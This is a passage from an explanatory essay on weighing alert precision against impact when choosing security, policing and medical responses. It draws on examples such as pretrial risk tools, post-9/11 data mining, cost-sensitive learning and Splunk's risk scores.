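The displacement argument is a strong reason to read the more precise alerts first when the attacks they might reveal would be equally harmful. Ranking alerts is harder when they differ in both precision and impact. The argument is a weaker reason to ignore the less precise alerts. After reading Pattern B's 12 alerts, the analysts have 288 hours left, which they should use for Pattern A unless they have more useful work.

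The company should also hire more analysts, because checking the 716 unopened alerts would cost $71,600 and stop thefts worth about $5.6 million. Displacement is a more serious problem for an organisation that can't expand quickly, such as a police force that needs experienced investigators or a security team in the middle of a large incident.

### Who pays for a false alert

A false alert wastes about an hour of the company's time if it leads only to an analyst's check, but it mostly harms the person flagged if it leads to a police visit, a search or detention. If the police visited every administrator behind a Pattern A alert, they would visit about 62 innocent people for each thief. Even if a theft would do more harm, each flagged administrator would be no more likely to be guilty.

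One response is to weigh the harm to innocent people against the benefit of the step, as the Tumbler Ridge calculation did with its $10,000 per false report. But if the feared loss is large enough, this method would justify almost any treatment of people who are almost certainly innocent. Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage, detaining the attacker would prevent it, and a wrongful detention does $100,000 of harm. The method would then justify detaining nearly 100,000 innocent people to stop one attacker. Many people would reject that conclusion even if they accepted every figure, because they think nobody should lose their liberty without substantial evidence against them in particular.

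A minimum is also useful in practice because the organisation that decides whom to detain usually chooses the $100,000 figure but does not pay it. It therefore has a reason to set the figure too low, and a fixed minimum gives some protection against that.

The principle has exceptions. Health authorities quarantine people who may have caught a dangerous infection, even though most turn out to be healthy. But a quarantine lasts only as long as the infection could take to appear, and it doesn't accuse anyone of a crime. Someone detained as a possible attacker may not be able to prove their innocence by waiting.

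### Predicting violence before trial

American courts face this problem when they decide whether to hold defendants in jail until trial. Risk assessment tools score more than a million defendants a year, and a "high risk" label can influence the decision. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) asks how often a "high risk" label for violence can be right. In most places, police re-arrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial.

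Pollanen's bound on precision is the odds form of Bayes' theorem, rearranged to give the likelihood ratio a tool needs. If b is the base rate and p the precision wanted, then

likelihood ratio ≥ p / (1 − p) × (1 − b) / b

For a label to be right half the time, the first fraction must be 1. At a base rate of 3%, the second is 97 / 3, so the tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve ratios between 2 and 6 at the thresholds courts use. The table gives the results for a tool with a likelihood ratio of 4.

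| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% precision | Precision with a likelihood ratio of 4 | People detained per violent offence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 17% | 6 |
| 3% | 32 | 11% | 9 |
| 2% | 49 | 8% | 13 |

The estimate of 2 to 6 rests partly on data that the news organisation ProPublica published about COMPAS, a commercial tool, in Broward County, Florida. Among 4,743 defendants, COMPAS gave the high-risk label to 39.6% of those who went on to reoffend violently and 9.2% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. The label was right 47% of the time, partly because 17.3% of all the defendants reoffended violently under the data's broad definition. At a base rate of 3%, the same likelihood ratio gives a precision of 12%. One county's data can't show how every tool performs, but studies of other tools also report weak discrimination. A review of 19 instruments found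 a median AUROC of 0.68 for violent reoffending.

Developers sometimes respond to poor results by recalibrating a tool, which means adjusting its scores to match the frequencies they observe. This can't raise the precision of the high-risk label. Suppose a tool scores defendants from 1 to 10 and a court treats 8 or above as high risk. Recalibration might replace the 8 with "12%", but the same defendants would still be above the cutoff, so the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the precision would stay the same. Recalibration can still be worth doing, because a judge learns more from "12%" than from "high risk".

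A court could raise the likelihood ratio by using a stricter cut-off, for example by labelling only defendants who score 10. Pollanen considers this for the Public Safety Assessment, the most widely used modern tool. Exceeding 50% precision at a 3% base rate would require a cut-off so strict that the tool flagged very few people and missed most of those who would go on to commit violence.

The last column of the table shows what Pollanen calls the number needed to detain, which is one divided by the precision. This figure assumes that detention prevents the offence. At a base rate of 3%, a court would detain nine people to prevent one violent offence, and eight of them would not have committed one. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the offence. Someone might accept nine detentions to prevent a murder but not an assault that causes minor injuries, and the category "violent felony"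 includes both.

The burden may also fall unevenly. Many tools count past arrests and similar records, which people in heavily policed areas collect more easily. In an example by Pollanen, two groups are equally likely to commit violence, and their violent members have similar records. But each risk factor appears in the records of 15% of the harmless people in one group and 35% in the other, so the same tool has a precision of 64% in the first group and 11% in the second. In the Broward County data, COMPAS wrongly flagged 14.2% of Black defendants and 4.9% of white defendants, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show that policing caused the difference.

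Pollanen considers the strongest objection to be that the base rate comes only from defendants whom judges released, since people in jail can't reoffend outside it. If judges detain the most dangerous defendants, the rate for all defendants would be higher, and a tool could reach the required precision with a lower likelihood ratio. This weakens the analysis, although Pollanen says it makes the analysis more conservative.

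The base rate would have to be much higher to change the conclusion. If it doubled from 3% to 6%, a tool would still need a likelihood ratio of about 16 to be right half the time. A tool with a ratio of 6, the top of Pollanen's range, would need a base rate of about 14%. Pollanen also cites a study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, which found that releasing defendants whom some but not all judges would detain raised violent crime by only about 0.5 percentage points. The study provides little evidence about the defendants nearly every judge detains, but courts hardly need a tool to identify them.

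Pollanen uses 50% as a point of comparison, not as a proposed legal requirement. American federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" that a defendant is dangerous, a standard that federal judges in a 1982 survey put at about 75% on average. Pollanen recommends only that courts not rely on a high-risk label for a confident decision to detain when its precision is below 20%, and that any such label come with a plain statement of how often it is right. At a base rate of 3%, none of the tools in Pollanen's range would reach 20%, but at 5% the best of them would. The mathematics can show which tools meet a minimum precision, but not what that minimum should be. Pollanen also limits the argument to decisions that take away someone's liberty, so it doesn't rule out using the same scores to offer a defendant help.

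### Searching for terrorists in data

Both arguments for a minimum precision featured in a dispute over data mining after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2002 DARPA set up an office whose projects included Total Information Awareness, a research programme on finding signs of terrorism in large collections of data. DARPA (2003) argued that there was far more information than people could handle unaided, and that automating the simpler work would give analysts more time for difficult judgements. Critics thought the technology would leave analysts with less time. Congress ended the programme's funding in 2003 over privacy concerns, but the dispute over data mining continued.

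Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, made the best-known case against searching everyone's records for patterns that might indicate terrorism. Jonas was an engineer at IBM and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argued that banks can learn what credit card fraud looks like from thousands of examples a year, but terrorist attacks are too few and too different from one another to reveal a useful pattern. They did not object to starting with a known suspect and tracing that person's contacts.

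Jonas and Harper also made the base-rate argument. A test that wrongly flags 1% of harmless people would flag about three million Americans. Companies that use data mining to target advertisements tolerate similar failures, with more than 90% of recipients not responding. An unwanted advertisement wastes about a dollar, whereas a false lead about terrorism wastes investigators' time and puts an innocent person under suspicion. They warned that following such leads would "detract directly" from pursuing genuine ones.

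Jonas and Harper illustrated what a genuine lead needs with the case of Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers. In August 2001 the FBI knew of his links to al-Qaeda and thought he might be in the United States. It classed the search for him as routine, allowed 30 days and assigned it to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. More attention to this lead might have disrupted the plot. The case shows that neglecting a good lead can do serious harm, but Jonas and Harper blame the neglect on poor focus and communication, not on large numbers of false alerts from data mining.

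Another of their examples supports their position less than they suggest. Shortly after the attacks, Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, searched its records for people who might have ties to terrorists and produced a list of 1,200 names, including five of the 19 hijackers. Jonas and Harper treat the list as a failure because more than 99% of it was wrong, but it would have been very valuable before the attacks. Even at $10,000 a person, investigating everyone on it would have cost $12 million, which is very little compared with the loss of nearly 3,000 lives.

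Their stronger criticism is that Asher already knew who the attackers were and how they had operated, so he might have been far worse at identifying them before the attacks. He also selected people partly by ethnicity and religion. His list included about 1,195 people who had nothing to do with the attacks, and detaining them would have been indefensible.

In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007), who ran a technology policy research centre, answered Jonas and Harper before a Senate committee. He agreed that even a highly accurate search for terrorists would flag mostly innocent people, but argued that critics wrongly imagined a single search with serious consequences for everyone it flagged. He said a real system would work in stages, each looking more closely only at people flagged by the previous stage. It could also look for preparations for an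 attack, such as identity theft and weapons purchases, which are more common than attacks and so easier to learn from.

Taipale also argued that a search is useful if it finds terrorists at a higher rate than investigators would find them otherwise, even if most of its results are wrong. He quoted a blog post in which Jonas himself had called data mining useful for deciding which of too many suspects to investigate first. This reply is convincing when investigators already have a list of suspects to work through, but less so when the search creates millions of new suspects.

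In *Information Awareness* (2003), Jensen, Rattigan and Blau provided some of the technical support for searching in stages. They simulated 1,000 groups of five people, with a 2% chance that any group was a terrorist cell. A first pass gave each person an imperfect score. A second pass averaged that score with the scores of the person's contacts, and it separated terrorists from others better at every threshold. Jensen and colleagues warned that the method would hardly help against lone attackers, that it could wrongly flag whole groups of similar people, and that terrorists could avoid contact with one another. Terrorists were also at least 200 times as common in the simulation as in the country, since Jensen and colleagues wrote that even very high estimates put potential terrorists at fewer than one in 10,000 Americans. At the real rate, almost all the alerts from the second pass could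 still be false, even if it improves on the first.

Tracing the contacts of known suspects, the method Jonas and Harper preferred, can also have low precision. Stellar Wind, a secret surveillance programme of the National Security Agency, gave the FBI tips about phone numbers and email addresses linked to suspected terrorists. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2015) reported that the FBI's lawyers examined a sample of the tips from 2001 to 2004 and judged that 1.2% had made a significant contribution, such as identifying a terrorist or helping to recruit an informant. That is close to Pattern A's 1.6%. The lawyers later reviewed leads from the programme's wiretaps between August 2004 and January 2006 and found that none had been useful.

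The two sides disagreed less about what should happen to a person after a match. Taipale wanted a match to lead only to further investigation and never automatically to serious consequences. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that defended Total Information Awareness, wanted the law to impose the same limit and to give people a way to correct false matches. Harper (2007) still objected to the investigations themselves, saying in Senate testimony that they would expose law-abiding Americans to scrutiny for lawful behaviour.

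A committee of experts reached a similar position in the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). It concluded that searching for patterns could help people decide where to use scarce investigators, but that nobody should be arrested, searched or denied rights because of a match alone. It also agreed with much of Jonas and Harper's criticism. Ordinary people often travel somewhere new or make unusual purchases, and the more kinds of behaviour a search combines, the more people will look unusual in some way. The committee was more optimistic about screening luggage, because airport screeners come across many forbidden items and can open a bag to check whether an alert was right.

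### What a 10% minimum would discard

If a company required a precision of at least 10% for every step, including an analyst's check, it would ignore all of Pattern A's alerts. Each has a 1.6% chance of a $500,000 loss, for an expected loss of about $7,900, and costs $100 to check. The company would also ignore the narrower version of Pattern A, whose precision is 6.3%. Yet it would check an alert with a 10% chance of a $2,000 loss, an expected loss of only $200.

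A defender of the minimum can reply that $100 understates the cost of a check when analysts are short of time. If a more precise alert is waiting, an analyst who spends an hour on Pattern A might miss the chance to stop another theft. If the waiting alert has a 10% chance of being a $500,000 theft, the expected loss is $50,000, far more than $7,900.

This reply works only if there are enough precise alerts to fill the analysts' time, which is unlikely when attacks are rare. The company has 20 attacks a month. If each produces at most one alert, a 10% minimum on combined precision allows at most 200 alerts. Reading them takes 200 hours, which would leave at least 100 of the team's 300 hours unused, however good its detectors were. A 50% minimum would leave at least 260 hours unused.

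A minimum precision could still push the people who write detection rules to improve them. Experiments on alarm fatigue have investigated whether people become careless about alarms that are usually false. If they do, a minimum might also keep analysts attentive. But the company can get much of this benefit by reading the most precise alerts first and improving the noisy rules, without giving up the thefts that only a noisy rule detects.

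### Which steps need a minimum

The strongest case for a minimum precision applies it only to steps that seriously harm the person flagged, not to checks. An analyst needs only the break-even precision, one in 5,000 in this example, to look at an administrator's export. Locking the account for an hour calls for somewhat better evidence because it interrupts someone's work. Dismissing the administrator, searching a home or jailing someone should require a much higher probability that the alert is correct, and a larger feared loss alone should not waive that requirement.

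The minimum for each step should apply to all the evidence available when someone takes that step. A Pattern A alert alone does not justify an arrest. But if the analyst's check shows that the administrator sent the file to a criminal group and deleted the logs, an arrest may be reasonable, even though the first alert had only a 1.6% chance of being real. A rule that discarded the alert for its low precision would have prevented anyone from finding that evidence.

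The FBI's procedures work somewhat like this. The US Government Accountability Office's *Oversight Efforts of Opening and Conducting Assessments Should be Strengthened* (2026) explains that agents can open an assessment, a preliminary inquiry, without specific facts that point to a crime or threat. They need an authorised purpose and a clear objective, and they must use the least intrusive method. Full investigations have different requirements. The FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments between 2018 and 2024, and about 14% of the Type I/II assessments became investigations.

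A 50% minimum for opening assessments would have ruled those out. Whether they were worth opening depends on what they found and how much they intruded on the people who turned out to be harmless. Searching public records can be reasonable even when it will probably find nothing. Questioning a person's employer needs better grounds, because the person may lose their job even if the FBI closes the file the next day.

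## Multiplying precision by impact to decide

A third policy is to multiply an alert's precision (the probability that it is real) by its impact (the loss if nobody acts). The result is the *expected loss per alert*, which is then compared with the cost of acting. For Pattern A, it is 1.6% of $500,000, or about $7,900. This is an average. If the company ignored all 1,016 alerts, 16 would cost it $500,000 each and the other 1,000 would cost nothing.

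### Break-even precision

A step is worthwhile if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

precision × impact × share of the loss prevented > cost of the step

The share of the loss prevented is 100% if the step always stops the attack completely, and lower if it sometimes fails or comes too late. Dividing both sides by the impact and this share gives a general formula for the break-even precision:

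break-even precision = cost of the step / (impact × share of the loss prevented)

For the $100 review of a Pattern A alert, the break-even precision is one in 5,000, or 0.02%. The company could instead shut down its customer database until it is sure that nothing is wrong. If that also stops the theft but costs $20,000 in lost business, the break-even precision is 4%. Pattern A's precision of 1.6% is about 80 times the break-even for a review but less than half the break-even for a shutdown, so the alert justifies only the review.

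| Step | Cost | Break-even precision | Average gain or loss per Pattern A alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by an analyst | $100 | 0.02% | gain of $7,800 |
| Shutdown of the database | $20,000 | 4% | loss of $12,100 |

Shutting down the database after every alert would cost $20.3 million a month and prevent thefts worth $8 million. If attackers have usually taken half the data by the time a shutdown begins, the shutdown prevents only half the loss and breaks even at 8% precision.

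The rule uses only averages. A 0.1% chance of losing $50 million and a 10% chance of losing $500,000 both have an expected loss of $50,000, but the larger loss might bankrupt the company. The company would then have good reason to pay more than $50,000 to avoid that risk, just as people pay more to insure their houses than they can expect to claim. It can allow for this by adding the harm of a bankruptcy to the impact. It should also add any harm to outsiders to the cost of the step, although this does not answer the moral objection to detaining people who are almost certainly innocent.

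### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Pauker and Kassirer (1975), in *Therapeutic Decision Making*, proposed a way to calculate a threshold, so that the doctor should treat the patient only if the probability of disease is above it.

Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treating a patient who has it and H the harm of treating a patient who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which gives

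treatment threshold = H / (H + B)

If a treatment adds an average of 24 months to the life of a patient with the disease and takes one month from the life of a patient without it, the threshold is 1 / 25, or 4%. The database shutdown has the same threshold because its benefit is also 24 times its harm. Stopping a real theft saves the company $480,000 after the cost of the shutdown, and a needless shutdown costs it $20,000.

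Only this ratio matters, so a decision-maker doesn't have to put a price on either a theft or a shutdown. A company could ask how many needless shutdowns it would accept to stop one theft. If the answer is 24, it should shut down the database whenever at least one alert in 25 is real.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first and derived two thresholds. A doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. For a Pattern A alert, the analyst's review corresponds to the test and the shutdown to the treatment. In *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017), Felder and Mayrhofer extended the method to treatments that sometimes fail. In the security formula, this corresponds to setting the share of the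 loss prevented below 100%.

### When a false alarm costs more as the stakes rise

Computer scientists apply the same rule to programs that learn to classify cases. These programs usually aim to be right as often as possible, so they label a payment as fraud only if fraud is more likely than not. That 50% threshold makes sense only if the two kinds of mistake are equally costly. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommended estimating the probability and then choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. A bank can therefore be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, illustrates the method with a lending problem from Elkan's paper.

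Elkan illustrated the card decision with example figures. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. For a payment of x dollars, these figures imply that the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is above (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

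| Size of payment | Probability of fraud at which refusal breaks even |
|---|---|
| $100 | 15.5% |
| $1,000 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | 2.1% |
| $100,000 | 2.0% |

When a review costs a fixed $100, multiplying the impact by a hundred divides the break-even precision by a hundred. In Elkan's example, raising the payment from $1,000 to $100,000 only lowers the threshold from 3.8% to 2.0%, and no payment is large enough to bring it below 1.96%. The bank has more to lose from a large fraud, but it also gives up more income when it refuses a large legitimate payment. Drastic security steps may work the same way, because shutting down a bigger payment system can prevent a bigger theft but also interrupts more business. A more severe threat therefore doesn't always make a shutdown easier to justify.

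Elkan's bank uses the size of each payment, not the average. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (2001), a note in a data-mining newsletter, Elkan wrote that in many applications both the costs and the probabilities differ from case to case. Pattern A's $500,000 is also an average, since some administrators export ten addresses and others export ten million. If large exports are as likely as small ones to be thefts, the $20,000 shutdown is worthwhile for any file whose theft would cost more than about $1.3 million.

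Elkan also warned that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points, and suggested measuring every outcome from the situation just before the decision. For instance, a manager might enter $500,000 as the gain from stopping a theft and another $500,000 as the loss from missing it. That counts the same money twice and makes the shutdown appear to break even at 2% instead of 4%.

### Damage and response costs in intrusion detection

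*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) brought costs into the detection of network break-ins. Some of the same researchers had already worked on credit card fraud. In that setting, *Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection* (Stolfo, Fan and colleagues) had found that accuracy and ROC analysis were misleading measures of a detector.

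Lee and colleagues gave each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost on a common scale. They multiplied both by the importance of the target, from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. A missed attack incurs its full damage cost. A correctly detected attack incurs the response cost, plus any damage that the response fails to prevent. A false alarm incurs the response cost, plus a penalty for disrupting legitimate activity. When the detector reports an attack, their system responds if the damage cost exceeds the response cost, and otherwise only records the event.

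This rule does not account for how likely the report is to be correct. Dividing each response cost by the damage cost gives the precision needed to justify that response, assuming it prevents all the damage and leaving out the penalty for false alarms.

| Type of attack | Damage cost | Response cost | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains full control of a machine | 100 | 40–60 | 40–60% |
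| Outsider gains an ordinary user's access | 50 | 20–40 | 40–80% |
| Attacker makes a service unavailable | 30 | 10–15 | 33–50% |
| Attacker scans the network for information | 2 | 5–7 | never worthwhile |

Lee and colleagues tested their system on data from DARPA's 1998 evaluation, which simulated a military network. Ignoring every attack would have cost 38,256 units, and perfect detection with the best responses would have cost 24,046. Their six models saved 88% to 96% of the difference when they ignored scans, but only 71% to 79% when they responded to every attack they reported. Scans were the only attacks that cost more to respond to than to ignore.

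Leaving precision out did little harm in this test. All the models' mistakes together, including false alarms, raised the cost by at most 7% above the minimum. But on a network where only 1.6% of reports were real, the same rule would spend at least 40 units on each report of an attacker taking full control, to prevent an average of 1.6 units of damage.

### Ranking alerts when time is short

Break-even precision helps a team decide whether an alert is worth reviewing. A team with more worthwhile alerts than it can review must also decide which to review first. Lee and colleagues noted that an overloaded team may raise its thresholds and start to miss real attacks, and recommended concentrating on the most damaging intrusions. Whether that works depends on how often alerts about those intrusions are real.

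In this example, the company's analysts have 300 hours a month to review alerts from three patterns, and each review takes an hour. Pattern A is the earlier rule about bulk exports. Pattern B is a new rule that flags suspicious changes to suppliers' bank details, not the earlier one about distant logins. Pattern C flags common malware on employees' laptops.

| Pattern | Alerts a month | Precision | Impact | Expected loss per alert |
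|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bulk exports | 1,016 | 1.6% | $500,000 | $7,900 |
| B: changed bank details | 50 | 40% | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| C: malware on laptops | 400 | 60% | $2,000 | $1,200 |

If the analysts rank alerts by impact, they spend all 300 hours on Pattern A, and if they rank by precision, they spend them all on Pattern C. If they rank by precision times impact, they review the 50 alerts from Pattern B and then 250 from Pattern A. The next table shows the average number of real attacks analysts find under each ranking and the loss those attacks would have caused. It repeats the comparison with Pattern A's precision reduced to 0.1%, as happens when attacks become much rarer and the rule stays the same.

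| Pattern A's precision | Rank by | Alerts reviewed | Real attacks found | Expected loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | Impact | 300 from A | 5 | $2.4 million |
| 1.6% | Precision | 300 from C | 180 | $0.36 million |
| 1.6% | Product | 50 from B, 250 from A | 24 | $3.0 million |
| 0.1% | Impact | 300 from A | 0.3 | $0.15 million |
| 0.1% | Precision | 300 from C | 180 | $0.36 million |
| 0.1% | Product | 50 from B, 250 from C | 170 | $1.3 million |

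At a precision of 1.6%, ranking by impact does fairly well and ranking by precision does very badly. At 0.1%, ranking by impact is the worst of the three. A data theft is equally severe in both cases, so a team that looks only at severity would keep the same order. Ranking by the product of precision and impact does best both times because it moves Pattern A from second place to last when precision falls.

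Ranking by precision finds 180 attacks in either case, so a manager who judged the analysts by the number of real attacks they found would prefer it. But those attacks are infected laptops, at $2,000 each. At a precision of 1.6%, the 24 attacks found by ranking by precision times impact would have done about eight times as much damage.

The team can order the patterns correctly without knowing Pattern A's exact precision. An alert from Pattern A has a higher expected loss than one from Pattern C if Pattern A's precision is above 0.24%, and a higher expected loss than one from Pattern B if it is above 4%. Between these figures, the right order is B, A, C.

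When time is short, an hour spent on Pattern C leaves one alert from Pattern A unread, with an expected loss of $7,900. An alert from Pattern C then isn't worth opening even if it is certain to be real, because the malware would do only $2,000 of damage.

### What the product leaves out

The ranking above works because every review takes an hour and prevents the whole loss. In practice reviews differ, so the team should rank alerts by the expected loss they can prevent per hour of work. If an analyst can check an infected laptop in five minutes but needs four hours to contact a supplier and trace a payment, the order changes. Reviewing Pattern C now prevents $14,400 of expected loss an hour, compared with $7,900 for Pattern A and $5,000 for Pattern B. The team covers about $2.6 million of expected loss in its 300 hours if it follows that order. If it ranked alerts only by precision times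 impact, it would spend 200 hours on Pattern B and cover $1.8 million.

The share of the loss that a review prevents can matter just as much. A bulk export may take a few minutes, and an analyst who opens the alert the next morning can do little except start the clean-up. If reviewing a Pattern A alert prevents only 10% of the loss, the review is worth about $790, less than the $1,200 for a Pattern C alert. The company might do better to delay large exports automatically until someone has reviewed them, which would make each review more useful without changing precision or impact.

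Expected loss per alert also doesn't account for the number of alerts. Pattern B has the highest expected loss per alert, but its alerts total only $1 million of expected loss a month, compared with $8 million for Pattern A. An analyst choosing the next alert should use the loss per alert, while a manager deciding which kind of attack deserves a better detector or a larger budget needs the monthly total.

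Even the total covers only attacks that trigger an alert. Pattern A misses four of the 20 thefts each month, and no alert's score includes the $2 million they cost. A company could even raise its scores by detecting fewer attacks. The narrower version of Pattern A has an expected loss per alert of about $31,000, four times that of the original rule, but it misses eight thefts instead of four. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a team with only 300 hours. A team that could read all 1,016 alerts from the original rule would raise its average score by switching, but it would miss four more thefts a month.

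### Splunk's risk score

Commercial security software already contains versions of this calculation. Splunk, whose products many companies use to search their security logs, publishes ready-made detection rules with a risk score for each. Splunk's *How are risk score calculated for RBA* (2025) gives the formula, where RBA stands for risk-based alerting:

risk score = impact × confidence / 100

Impact and confidence both run from 0 to 100. Confidence is the judgement of the person who wrote the rule, although Splunk describes it as a measure of how accurately the rule identifies genuine threats without false positives, which sounds like precision. Splunk calls both numbers "somewhat arbitrary". Splunk's *Attempted Credential Dump From Registry via Reg exe* describes a rule that looks for attempts to export stored password data from Windows, and gives it an impact of 90 and a confidence of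 100, for a score of 90. If confidence meant precision, a value of 100 would mean that every alert from this rule was real.

No single confidence value is right for every customer, because precision depends on the base rate. Pattern A, with an impact of 90 and its true precision as the confidence, would score 80 where 1% of sessions are attacks, but only 1.4 at the company in the example.

*Getting Started with Risk Based Alerting* (Marrable, 2022), a guide from a consultancy that works with Splunk's software, comes closer to using precision. Marrable multiplies a severity score by a factor that depends on the expected percentage of true alerts. But every percentage from 0% to 10% gets the same factor of 0.1, so a rule would keep its score if its precision fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, the change that moved Pattern A from second place to last.

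Splunk now gives the formula less prominence, though it has not abandoned it. The manual for version 7.3 of Splunk's Enterprise Security product gave the example of an impact of 80 and a confidence of 70 producing a score of 56. The version 8.2 manual omits the formula and tells administrators that they can edit the scores. The published rules have changed too. Splunk used to list the same impact, confidence and score for a rule about copying sensitive parts of the Windows registry. Splunk's *Extraction of Registry Hives* records that the company renamed this rule and updated its logic. The replacement, *Windows Sensitive Registry Hive Dump Via CommandLine*, has a score of 50 and no separate figures for impact or confidence. This fits the file format introduced in *Now Available*, Splunk's announcement of version 5.0 of the rule collection. The format stores a single score for each user or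 machine.

The formula remains as advice on how to choose that score. *Operationalizing Entity Risk Scoring in Splunk Enterprise Security 8.3+*, by a Splunk employee who writes as 7thdrxn, still recommends the company's impact and confidence guidelines to customers who write their own rules.

Splunk has also begun to use measured results in a separate score, which combines a week of alerts about the same user or machine. In summer 2026, version 8.6 restored three multipliers to this score (Splunk, 2026). According to Splunk, one gives more weight to rules with a strong record of true alerts relative to false ones. The other two give more weight to rules that rarely raise alerts, and the software averages all three. A rule's record therefore affects the score, but the score is still not a probability multiplied by a loss. The November 2026 release notes for version 8.8 list no further change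 to the scoring.

### Counting the probability twice

A team multiplying precision by impact must check that its impact figure doesn't already include probability. Product labels can be misleading. VMware gives each alert from its NSX network detection software an "impact score", but calculates it from both the severity of the threat and the confidence that the detection is correct. VMware's separate severity rating assumes that the alert is not a false positive, so that is the figure to multiply by precision. 7thdrxn calls Splunk's risk score the "severity" of an event, but recommends that customers base it on both impact and confidence.

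If a score already includes the probability of an attack, multiplying it by precision counts that probability twice. The error is greatest for patterns with the lowest precision. A manager who receives the expected losses from the three-pattern example under the heading "risk" might mistake them for impacts and multiply them by precision again.

| Pattern | Correct expected loss per alert | After multiplying by precision again |
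|---|---|---|
| A: bulk exports | $7,900 | $124 |
| B: changed bank details | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| C: malware on laptops | $1,200 | $720 |

Pattern A drops from second place to last. If each review takes an hour, the analysts would spend their remaining 250 hours on infected laptops and cover $1.3 million of expected loss instead of $3.0 million. A Pattern A alert would also seem barely worth a $100 review, although the review prevents an average loss of $7,900.

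Sometimes probability is only partly counted twice. F5's *Understanding Risk Score* describes scoring attacks on websites by multiplying the likelihood that a request is malicious by its potential impact. The impact includes an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit the vulnerability within the next 30 days. This differs from the chance that a given request is an attack, but it still doesn't measure harm. A successful attack through a rarely exploited vulnerability can do as much damage as one through a commonly exploited one, but F5's method gives it a lower impact.

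A team can check whether a rating includes probability by asking whether it would rise if the alert were known to be real. A rating of impact alone would stay the same, because it already assumes a real attack.

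## The case for seeking more evidence before escalating

Multiplying precision by impact shows which steps are worthwhile on the evidence so far, but an organisation can often get better evidence before it chooses. On this view, a single weak pattern should lead only to a quick check, and its result should determine whether anyone takes a more disruptive step.

Suppose Pattern A's alerts arrive at night, when no analyst is available, so the company can only shut down its customer database or let the export continue. The alert alone doesn't justify the $20,000 shutdown, which breaks even at a precision of 4%. But a program could first check where the file is going. If nobody at the company has sent data there before, theft is much more likely.

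### Combining two signals

The odds form of Bayes' theorem also works for a second signal. Suppose 75% of the thefts that Pattern A flags go to an unfamiliar destination, compared with 1.5% of the harmless exports it flags. An unfamiliar destination then has a likelihood ratio of 50. The odds of theft after the alert were 16 to 1,000, so this second signal raises them to 800 to 1,000, a precision of 44%.

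The company might instead use an existing rule that flags unusually large outgoing transfers. Across all sessions, this rule also flags 75% of attacks and 1.5% of harmless sessions, so its ratio is also 50. But Pattern A selects bulk exports, which are often large whether or not they are thefts. Among the sessions Pattern A has flagged, the transfer rule flags 75% of the thefts and 37.5% of the harmless exports. Its ratio there is 2, so precision rises only to 3.1%.

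| Shut down the database after | Thefts stopped | Needless shutdowns | Precision | Monthly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every Pattern A alert | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% | loss of $12.3 million |
| Pattern A and unfamiliar destination | 12 | 15 | 44% | gain of $5.5 million |
| Pattern A and large transfer | 12 | 375 | 3.1% | loss of $1.7 million |

Multiplying the ratios measured across all sessions is valid only if the two signals are independent among attacks and also among harmless sessions. A team that wrongly assumed this independence for the transfer rule would expect 44% of its shutdowns to stop a theft, and would shut down the database 387 times a month. It can avoid the mistake by measuring the second signal's ratio only on alerts from the first. That ratio must be above 2.6 to justify a shutdown.

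### When a check is worth paying for

A check is worth the average amount by which it improves the decision. Without more evidence, the company's best choice is to leave the database running. Compared with that, the destination check gains the company $5.5 million over 1,016 alerts, so it is worth up to about $5,400 per alert. A perfect check would lead to 16 shutdowns, all of them necessary, and would be worth about $7,600 per alert, which is the most any check could be worth for this decision.

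The large-transfer check has no value here because its result would change the estimated probability of theft but not what the company does. The probability is 3.1% if the rule flags the export and 0.6% if it doesn't, and the company would leave the database running in both cases.

A check can also come too late to change the decision. Once the destination check has raised the probability to 44%, a further check could prevent a shutdown only if a reassuring result divided the odds by more than 19. If no available check is that strong, the company should act immediately. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for medical tests follow from the same reasoning, since a doctor should test only when the result could change the treatment.

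An export that passes the destination check can still be a theft. Of the 989 exports to familiar destinations, four (0.4%) are thefts, which is 20 times the break-even precision for a $100 review. If analysts could still prevent 5% of the loss the next morning, reviewing all 989 would just about break even.

### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

A conventional statistical test fixes the number of observations in advance. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for quality control that examines the evidence after every observation and stops as soon as it is strong enough. In the version that Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out, the tester does the following:

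1. Choose the detection rate wanted and the false-positive rate allowed.
2. Calculate two limits for the likelihood ratio. The upper limit is roughly the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. The lower limit is the share of attacks missed divided by the share of harmless cases cleared.
3. Start with a ratio of 1 and multiply it by the likelihood ratio of each new observation.
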